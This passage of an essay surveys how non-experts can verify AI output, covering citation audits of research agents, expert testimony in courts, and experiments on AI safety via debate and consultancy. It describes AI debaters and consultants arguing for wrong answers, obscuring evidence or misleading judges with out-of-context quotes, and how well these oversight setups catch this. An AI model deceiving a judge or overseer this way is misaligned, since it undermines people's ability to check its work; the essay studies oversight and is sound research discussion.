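Most of these models nearly always cite real pages about the right subject. A reader therefore has to read the cited page, rather than glance at it, to notice if it doesn't support the claim.

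More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its search tools, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 uses, the figure fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Yet an official would probably trust a report based on 150 searches more than one based on two.

The counting method may explain part of this drop. The audit applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. A model that summarises several pages before citing one would therefore score badly, even if the citation was meant only for the last sentence. The researchers also checked only 50 to 100 of the AI judge's decisions by hand.

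Other audits have produced quite different figures. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two more audits. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same collection as the audit with the highest scores, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two. The audits tested different systems and counted support differently, so they don't establish a single error rate.

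None of these percentages measures whether the sources represent the evidence as a whole. Venkit found that research agents often gave one-sided answers to debatable questions, even when they cited sources thoroughly. Menick and colleagues had warned of the same problem: a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Every citation in a one-sided answer could still pass the other three checks. In debates about science, a debater can similarly use true evidence to mislead.

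### Whether readers look

A citation protects a reader only if somebody checks it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions.

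People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones but, according to the paper, still more than answers with none. Among the answers whose random citations people had checked, trust was no higher than for answers without citations.

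Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation to display the web address, so even those who checked may not have read the source. Participants also had little at stake, since they had made up the questions themselves and nothing depended on the answers.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar behaviour with several commercial chatbots. Users checked references most often in ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

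The official has more reason to check than these participants did, but so did the lawyers. She can check a random sample, as with the conference schedule, and a few citations are enough to expose a careless report. But if only 5% of the citations fail, five chosen at random will expose a failure just 23% of the time. A random sample also can't show that the one ruling the recommendation depends on is sound, so she should always read that ruling.

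### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

Checking takes time even when the sources are good. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns its human checkers that the citation for a sentence may be in an earlier paragraph, and that searching for the sentence's exact words may fail because the model has paraphrased its source. In Liu and colleagues' audit, checkers spent about four minutes on each short answer with citations, including time to rate its style and usefulness. Specialist material can take longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per medical review evaluating and fact-checking AI answers, most of which had no citations.

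In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often three AI models used a search tool to find an answer and how often the same models used it to check a proposed answer. One task was to identify a 1992 video game from clues about other games in its series, such as that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean looking through hundreds of titles, but checking a suggestion takes only a search or two per clue.

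| Average tool uses to find / to check | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 75.3 / 18.0 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 27.8 / 11.2 |
| BrowseComp-zh (the same in Chinese) | 48.3 / 9.0 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 38.2 / 6.3 |
| GAIA (mixed assistant tasks) | 17.4 / 10.6 | 9.7 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 5.8 |

Checking took less work than finding the answer in every case, but the difference almost vanished for K2 on the easier GAIA tasks. On a fourth set of questions, finding and checking were about equally hard, so the researchers did not use a checker there.

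Where the gap was wide, checking answers was also a better use of effort than generating more of them. GLM-4.5 answered 35.7% of the BrowseComp questions correctly when it took the most common answer from eight attempts. Increasing the attempts to 32 required about 560 more tool uses and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having the model check the original eight answers instead used about 100 more and raised accuracy to 45%.

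A check that takes little effort can still be unreliable. With 32 attempts at each question, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions. But even the strongest version tested, which combined more searching with more checking, chose the right answer for only 54%.

These questions suit a checker because each one lists the conditions its answer must meet. The legal claim in the bridge file has no such list, but a lawyer could write one in advance. For example, it could require that the ruling concerns a long-term restriction, that the authority imposed the restriction for safety, and that no higher court has overturned the ruling. Another model could then easily check most of the conditions. The official would still depend on the lawyer to include every condition that matters.

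## Courts that must choose between disagreeing experts

Suppose the haulage firm sues over the weight limit. Its engineer testifies that the bridge can carry the lorries safely, and the authority's engineer testifies that it cannot. A judge or jury with no engineering training has to decide whom to believe. Their one advantage over the official is that they hear a case from each side.

### Hand's objection

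In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became one of America's best-known judges, doubted that this advantage was enough. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) recounts that he asked how jurors could judge between two statements that each rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, and for the same reason they cannot tell which expert is right. Hand proposed that a neutral expert, or a board of them, advise the jury on the general scientific truths that applied to the case.

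Saks (2023) considers the common answer, that jurors can at least judge which witness is more credible, more of an illusion than a solution. An expert can be sincere, calm and wrong, and lawyers choose experts partly for how well they come across. In 1858 the US Supreme Court complained that opposing expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount" (quoted in *Trials & tribulations*).

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

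In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records.

The experts' arguments seldom help a novice directly. Most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She also cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But if one engineer rebuts every point against him while the other leaves several unanswered, a juror can infer that the first probably knows more, even if she can't assess a single rebuttal. Goldman calls this evidence delicate, because a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly. It would be weaker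 still in a debate between AI systems, since a language model can produce some reply to almost any objection.

Counting the experts on each side is tempting, but it can mislead. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which states how far new evidence should change a person's confidence. Suppose expert X says the bridge is safe. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(X says "safe" | it is safe) / P(X says "safe" | it is not safe).

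If X says "safe" for 80% of safe bridges and 20% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 4. A juror who began at 50% should move to 80%. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the juror should multiply the ratio by

P(Y agrees | X says "safe" and is right) / P(Y agrees | X says "safe" and is wrong).

If Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers, this second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This can happen even if Y doesn't follow X blindly. The table continues the example with different versions of Y.

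| Expert Y | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Juror's confidence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies X 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Independent and as accurate as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

A minority of experts can therefore have the stronger case. Three independent experts, each as accurate as X, together provide a likelihood ratio of 64, while nine experts who all copy one such expert provide a ratio of 4.

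Experts can read each other's work and still be independent. Y might run a separate experiment, or might examine X's reasons, look for objections that X had missed, and agree only after answering them. The novice needs some reason to think that Y did one of these things. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the novice could presume independence unless she had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often get their views from the same person. An official who consults several AI models trained on much the same text should be equally reluctant to presume that the models are independent.

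Credentials have a similar weakness. A university or professional body certifies people who have mastered what it considers the fundamentals of a field, so a degree shows agreement with the certifiers. That doesn't help a court if the certifiers are wrong, or if both experts have degrees, as they usually do.

An outsider can more easily discover whether an expert has an interest in the outcome. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund research on their more promising drugs. Evidence of interest is most useful when only one expert has something to gain, but in a lawsuit each side normally pays its own expert. A bias that a whole discipline shares is much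 harder for a novice to notice.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can use them even if she can't answer questions in the field herself, because a claim that only specialists can assess at first may become easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked. Repeated success of this kind is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers. Proven experts can also train others or vouch for them, which gives the novice evidence about people whose own records she has not seen.

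But a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research a witness's past, as Goldman concedes. The road authority could do better by recording its model's forecasts and comparing them with later inspections. The record would help it check claims like "this girder will last the winter", but would be little help with "no safer option exists", because nobody builds the alternatives.

### Intellectual due process

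The legal scholar Scott Brewer took a harsher view of courts in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines that mathematicians disagree over whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and someone proposes that about a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both groups and decide. Few people would accept the result as mathematics, yet courts settle scientific disputes this way.

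Brewer argues that a court that takes away someone's money or liberty owes the parties both a fair hearing and a reasoned, non-arbitrary route to its findings of fact. He calls the second requirement intellectual due process. If the experts have similar credentials and the jurors can't follow the science, the jurors' choice between the experts is arbitrary. They may judge the experts by demeanour, which Brewer thinks is especially untrustworthy in a legal system where lawyers pay well for experts with a persuasive manner. He concludes that whoever decides such a case should have the scientific training to understand it.

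Goldman's account contains one possible reply to Brewer. A juror who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to believe that the expert's are good. This reply works only where the juror has such reasons, and in a trial between two well-qualified, well-paid experts she may have very few.

The legal sociologist Richard Lempert argues that jurors often need less science than Brewer supposes. Hans describes Lempert's example of a trade secrets trial whose chemistry seemed to mystify the jury. All but one of the jurors still favoured sensible verdicts, because a fair decision did not require understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Lempert's argument works for that trial but not for the Fermat dispute, where the only question to decide is technical.

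Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, accepts that courts owe litigants this kind of reasoning but argues that many judges habitually avoid the science and rely on convenient rules with little scientific basis. As a result, they exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence. If she is right, better methods could fix much of the problem without replacing judges with scientists.

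### What a judge has to check

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. From 1923 the usual test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court changed the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. The company's experts said it did not. According to Undark (2020), the Daubert family assembled a team that interpreted the evidence differently.

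The Court told judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's testimony is relevant and scientifically valid. It suggested four questions:

- Can other people test the claim, and could a test show it to be false?
- Has the work gone through peer review or publication?
- What is the method's known or potential error rate?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) notes that the Court declined to call these four questions a definitive checklist. Goldman points out that two of them require the judge to turn again to the opinions of other experts. The Bendectin case shows how tempting it is to rely on those opinions. When the case returned to the appeal court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski acknowledged that publication doesn't guarantee trustworthy testimony, but he still treated it as a significant sign of good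 science, as Haack describes in *Peer Review and Publication* (2007). None of the family's experts had published on Bendectin, and the court ruled for the company without a trial.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side that calls an expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule and tightened the wording of the last requirement. The amendment's drafters objected that many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury.

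The last requirement is probably the hardest for a non-scientist. In the bridge case, a judge could learn fairly easily that engineers accept a certain load model, but deciding whether the model still applies to a girder with a 40-millimetre crack takes engineering knowledge.

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* cites a survey of state trial judges in which 91% considered it appropriate for judges to screen experts, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them to do so. Very few understood error rates or falsifiability. In a 2019 experiment, the psychologists Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera asked 111 judges to rule on testimony about an intelligence test. Some versions described an unreliable test, or an examiner who knew in advance what result to expect. These flaws did not affect whether the judges admitted the testimony.

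Lawyers' objections may not alert the judge to unsound research either. In an earlier study that Palo Alto University describes, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the opposing expert, whether or not the research was sound.

### Do cross-examination and opposing experts help?

When a judge admits flawed science, the jury has to notice the flaws. Researchers test whether jurors can do this with mock trials that vary only the quality of the science. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2008), 248 people each read about one of four versions of an expert's study. One version was sound, one had no comparison group, one compared groups that also differed in some other way (a confound), and one allowed the researcher's expectations to influence the result.

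McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, put the same kinds of flaw into a study presented in a child abuse case. Jurors rated the flawed study lower than the sound one only when it lacked a comparison group. Even then, they rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty if they learned that a journal had published the study.

In a second experiment, with 192 mock jurors, Chorn and Kovera tested whether cross-examination helps jurors see such flaws. In some versions, the expert admitted under questioning that her intelligence test might be invalid, because she had tested only children who school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Jurors who heard this questioning judged the flawed testing no more accurately than jurors who did not. Two earlier studies did find that cross-examination helped people notice a missing comparison group, but that is the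 flaw they are most likely to notice anyway.

Studies of cross-examining forensic experts have had mixed results. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) found that cross-examining an expert who had linked a bullet to a gun did not affect verdicts. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that cross-examination made people less certain of such evidence, and that further questions from the expert's own side did not restore their certainty. The 2025 study had only 114 participants.

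An opposing expert usually has a larger effect. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial that included fingerprint evidence. CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre behind the study, reports how many voted to convict:

| Fingerprint experts heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Also a defence expert on the general risk of error | 58% |
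| Also a defence expert who found the print unusable | 38% |
| Also a defence expert who said the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

These figures show that an opposing expert can sway jurors, but not that hearing one helps them judge correctly more often. The researchers did not vary whether the prosecution's expert was right, so a mistaken defence expert might have lowered convictions just as much.

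Suppose half of all expert testimony is sound, and jurors accept 80% of both sound and flawed testimony. If an opposing expert lowers both rates to 50%, jurors accept less flawed testimony, but they reject 50% of sound testimony instead of 20%. They are right half of the time in either case. To improve their accuracy, the opposing expert has to lower their acceptance of flawed testimony more than their acceptance of sound testimony.

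Lora Levett and Kovera tested this directly, in an experiment that Hans reviews. A defence expert described either good or poor research, and some participants also read testimony from an opposing expert. The opposing testimony made participants more sceptical of the defence expert whether the research was good or poor. Participants noticed the difference in quality, but the opposing testimony did not make them more sensitive to it. So the experiments give little support to the hope that testimony from an opposing expert is enough for a layperson to tell which expert is right. They do not rule it out, because mock jurors usually read a summary or transcript and decide alone.

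### Real juries

Hans is more optimistic about actual trials. In a 1966 study, judges recorded how they would have decided cases that juries had heard, and they agreed with the jury 78% of the time in both criminal and civil trials. Later research found similar rates of disagreement in simple and complex cases. Hans infers that juries rarely go wrong by misunderstanding the evidence, since misunderstandings should be more common in complex cases. But judges may misunderstand it too. If judge and jury both believed the same wrong expert, their verdicts would count as agreement.

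Better evidence comes from 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses and researchers filmed the deliberations. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned what had caused the harm. Jurors who better understood the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence. In a separate mock trial about DNA evidence, jurors with less formal education learned the most from deliberating. An official who rules alone has no fellow jurors to explain the evidence. Some later experiments on AI debate, like juries, combine the views of several judges.

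Lempert examined 13 complex trials and considered two of the verdicts hard to defend. In one, several workers sued over asbestosis, a lung disease. The plaintiffs' expert said the disease was progressive, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every worker would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called nobody to explain this. The jurors reasoned sensibly from what they heard, but the adversarial process could not protect them from an error that the defence failed to challenge.

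### Questioning the experts together

Courts in Australia, and later in England, have tried to learn more from experts' disagreements through *concurrent evidence*, also known as "hot-tubbing". The experts meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they give evidence side by side. The judge takes them through each dispute in turn, and they can question each other and comment on each other's answers.

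This may turn a question the judge cannot answer into one she can. The two bridge engineers might agree on every load calculation and disagree only about how often overloaded lorries will use the road, which a non-engineer can assess using traffic records. But a confident expert may dominate a hesitant one, and two experts with the same training may agree on a mistake.

Evaluations have relied mostly on participants' impressions. Hazel Genn's interim report on a pilot in Manchester (2012) found that judges, lawyers and experts were generally positive about the procedure, which they thought saved time and made opinions easier to compare. An Australian tribunal's evaluation in 2005 was also favourable. Neither evaluation compared rulings with known correct answers, so neither can show whether judges choose the right expert more often.

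Chin, San Roque and McFadden complain that much of the argument over expert procedures, such as codes of conduct and court-appointed experts, has ignored research on similar reforms in science. They read that research as showing that procedures can work if they target the points where researchers are most likely to go wrong in doing and reporting their work. Concurrent evidence comes after each expert has formed an opinion. If one expert has left out an inconvenient test result, the judge will hear about it only if the other expert knows it exists.

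## Two AI debaters and a judge who cannot read the text

An expert witness can keep quiet about an inconvenient test result if the opposing expert has never heard of it. This is harder for an AI model whose opponent is a copy of itself, because the copy has the same information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate game between two equally strong AIs with a weaker judge.

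### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debater who the judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses. Irving and colleagues mainly wanted to use the game to train models, but most of the experiments below test only whether debates help a judge find the right answer.

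The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth.

The game differs from a trial in two ways. The debaters choose what to argue for, so both can give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several others, which keeps the debate short.

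### One path through the argument

Suppose the claim that the bridge can carry 7.5 tonnes depends on three smaller claims, each of which depends on three more, and so on for eight levels. The bottom level contains 6,561 claims, such as the thickness of one steel plate in an inspection report. The official could look up any one of these claims but not all of them.

In a debate, the official looks up only one claim. The first model states the three claims that support its conclusion, and the second model picks one it considers false. The first model must then support that claim with three more, and the second picks one again. After eight picks they reach a claim at the bottom level, and the official checks it against the inspection report.

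If the conclusion is false, and each set of three claims would be enough to establish the claim above it, at least one of the first three claims must be false. The same is true at every level below. An opponent who always picks a false claim will therefore lead the official to a false claim at the bottom. If the conclusion is true and the first model supports it only with true claims, the opponent has no false claim to pick. In both cases, the official can find out which model was right with one check.

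She still has to see that each set of three claims is enough, which is a lot to ask of someone who doesn't know engineering. Irving and colleagues give an example where this check requires only addition. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if her two figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits they reach a single number, perhaps 1,023, which Alice has to call prime. Alice loses because the judge can check that 1,023 is divisible by 3. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute about the first billion billion numbers would take about sixty.

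### From NP to PSPACE

The claim that no safer repair package exists has no single certificate that can settle it, unlike a "yes" in an NP problem. Two statements can settle it if the official can compare any two packages. The first model names a package, and the second tries to name a safer one within the budget. If the second model would always find a safer package where one exists, the first can win only by naming the safest package the budget allows.

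Each additional statement lets the debate settle more complicated questions. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow with the size of the problem, up to some fixed power of it, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as questions such as who wins a board game of limited length if both players play perfectly. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

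The result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the wrong count. It also assumes the judge is a program that makes its final check without error. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy for debates with human judges.

Later theory relaxed the first assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer can win even with limited computing time. These debates still don't solve a problem exposed by earlier experiments, that an argument can contain a flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

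A more basic difficulty is that human judges tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an honest debater might never overcome this. They note that many judgements depend on several pieces of weak evidence taken together, while a debate follows only one line of argument. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it, but they are not sure this would work in general.

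### Debating a hidden picture

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters could see the whole image. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

The judge recognised 48.2% of the digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 85.2% of the games with four pixels and 88.9% of those with six. In these games, the liar had to name its digit at the start and keep to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the games with four pixels and 74.4% of those with six.

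However, the comparison favored debate, because the judge saw one random set of pixels while the debaters tried out thousands of moves before choosing theirs. A recent version of the experiment made the comparison fairer and added consultancy, in which one agent chose all the evidence. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in each image. As the consultant searched harder for persuasive squares, accuracy in consultancy fell by 3% to 23%, depending on the set of images, while accuracy in debate stayed about the same. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than a much simpler method, which showed the judge many random sets of squares and combined its verdicts.

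The experimenters also trained judges on squares chosen by the agents, so that the judges could learn to allow for the agents' tactics. Debate then did no better than consultancy overall. On handwritten digits, a judge who saw only the squares reached 95.8% accuracy with a consultant and at most 92.3% with debaters. The opponent here seems to have protected judges without this training from manipulation, but not to have helped them answer harder questions. Recognising a digit doesn't require a long chain of claims, so the mechanism behind the PSPACE result had little chance to work.

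### Stories the judge could skim

Several experiments with human judges and written arguments used QuALITY, the test of story comprehension from the study by Bowman and colleagues. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The writers attached up to three short passages from the story to each argument. The judges were 194 online workers, three per question, who had 90 seconds for each question and could look through the story during that time.

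The arguments did not help the workers, who were most accurate when they saw the passages without any arguments and least accurate when they saw only the story.

The writers had not replied to each other, which might have explained the result. The same group added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time, 16 judges selected for their performance in a pilot had up to five minutes for each ruling. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the replies as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

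These judges could search the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than the official would. Reading the arguments also took time they could have spent on the story. Later experimenters did not let judges see the story.

### Stories the judge never saw

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge either ruled or took a small score penalty to see another round. In the consultancy version, one person had twice as much space to defend an answer that was wrong half of the time.

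The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong rulings in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. In consultancy, 52% of the wrong rulings happened because the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates. When they replaced the human debaters and consultants with OpenAI's GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

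*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and software checked every quote against the story. The results come from 953 rulings by human judges and separate tests with AI judges.

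| Experiment | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (AI debaters) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues (AI debaters) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges' confidence also helped indicate which rulings were correct. In debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their rulings, and 94% of those confident rulings were correct. An authority could act on confident rulings and ask for more evidence in the other cases. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

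Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the AIs were. More persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate, because they improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which is a problem for the consultancy result. His group later repeated the test with a judge it had trained to give realistic probabilities and with debaters trained to win. Debate was still the only set-up in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

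The models may also have been bad at deceiving the judge. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, which a model trying to deceive the judge would not do. The researchers had to adjust the models' instructions to reduce this.

### What consultancy leaves out

Consultancy became the standard comparison because it resembles a common way of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model learns only to sound right. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this. Assigning the wrong answer half the time also gives consultancy and debate the same 50% starting point.

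But consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy hears it only half the time. Debate could therefore lead to more accurate judgments even if the debaters never answered each other.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the study that Michael described, also compares debate with double consultancy, which is a better baseline. The judge reads arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who don't respond to each other.

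| Questions | Consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for almost the whole gain on the easier questions and a little over half of it on the harder ones. Judges in this study were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Khan and colleagues similarly found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. In the theory, debate becomes more powerful as it gets longer, so these experiments mostly measure the value of hearing both sides and provide very little evidence about the theory.

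Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to measuring the judge's accuracy at all. A judge who believed whatever a mostly truthful model said would score very well without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth:

log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₂).

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an AI argues for it, and *p*₂ is the probability that she gives the wrong answer after an AI argues for it. If she believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If she believes both equally, the score is zero, however accurate the AI usually is. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems, where only the arguing models could use a calculator, debate scored highest and consultancy scored below a judge who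 answered alone.

Their objection is fair if the aim is to train honest models, but the official also needs to know whether debate makes her more accurate than simply accepting a model's answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. A person who accepted that model's answers would probably have done better than the human judges did with debate, but she would have no protection if the model started to lie.

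### Quotes and arguments

Verified quotes seem to have contributed more to these results than the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge with arguments only, quotes only, and both. The judge did worst with arguments only, because a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. It did best with quotes only, because adding arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges.

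As with GopherCite, a genuine quote may still mislead out of context. A second debater can respond by quoting the next paragraph, but this works only if it chooses its quotes well. When human judges ruled wrongly in these debates, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotes.

In the bridge case, a debater could quote the inspection report to prove the size of a crack, but no quote could prove that the girder will survive the winter, because that depends on reasoning about the crack. Khan and colleagues expect that debates in other fields would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data.

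### Access to a text and ability to reason

Researchers hide the text because they need debaters who are better than the judge. When Irving and colleagues suggested the method, few AI systems were better than people at anything suitable for a debate, so the researchers gave the debaters information the judge lacked as a substitute for better reasoning.

Hiding the story from the judge puts her at a disadvantage that is unusually easy to fix. She could answer the question if she had time to read, and a debater can show her the right paragraph. The official already has the whole bridge file but cannot understand the load calculations, so quoting them to her would not help.

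Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks of 128 questions each, using AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the three tasks with a hidden article, it also beat the judge answering alone, though not a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, where nothing was hidden and the questions included mathematics, logic and science, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. People judging debates about science may do better, but the hidden-text results can't establish that.

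Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its own answer, as the road authority's model would. With a single consultant, judges found wrong choices as convincing as right ones. In debate, they accepted right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong choices much more often. This is better than in the mock trials, where an opposing expert made people equally sceptical of good and bad research. However, these judges were AI models. Also, if the debater is almost always right, a small rise in the share of right choices rejected can outweigh the errors caught.

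These experiments are out of date as measures of what AI can do, because current models argue far better than GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini Pro 1.5, the debater that Kenton and colleagues used. The limits of the designs still apply, because they would test reading rather than reasoning even with stronger debaters.

### A judge who can check a little

Unlike a judge who can't see the story, the official could look up a few facts during the debate. A small recent experiment suggests that doing so can hinder a judge, even though it ought to help.

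Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The judge, another AI model, could not read the descriptions of these continents, but it could use a separate model to check whether they supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Judge as strong as the debaters | Much weaker judge |
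|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the last, which comes from 39. For the stronger judge, two checks raised the number of wrong rulings from 6 to 30.

Faulty checks caused some of the damage. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no" when the correct answer was that the text did not address the point, and the error counted against the honest debater. A better checking model would make fewer such mistakes.

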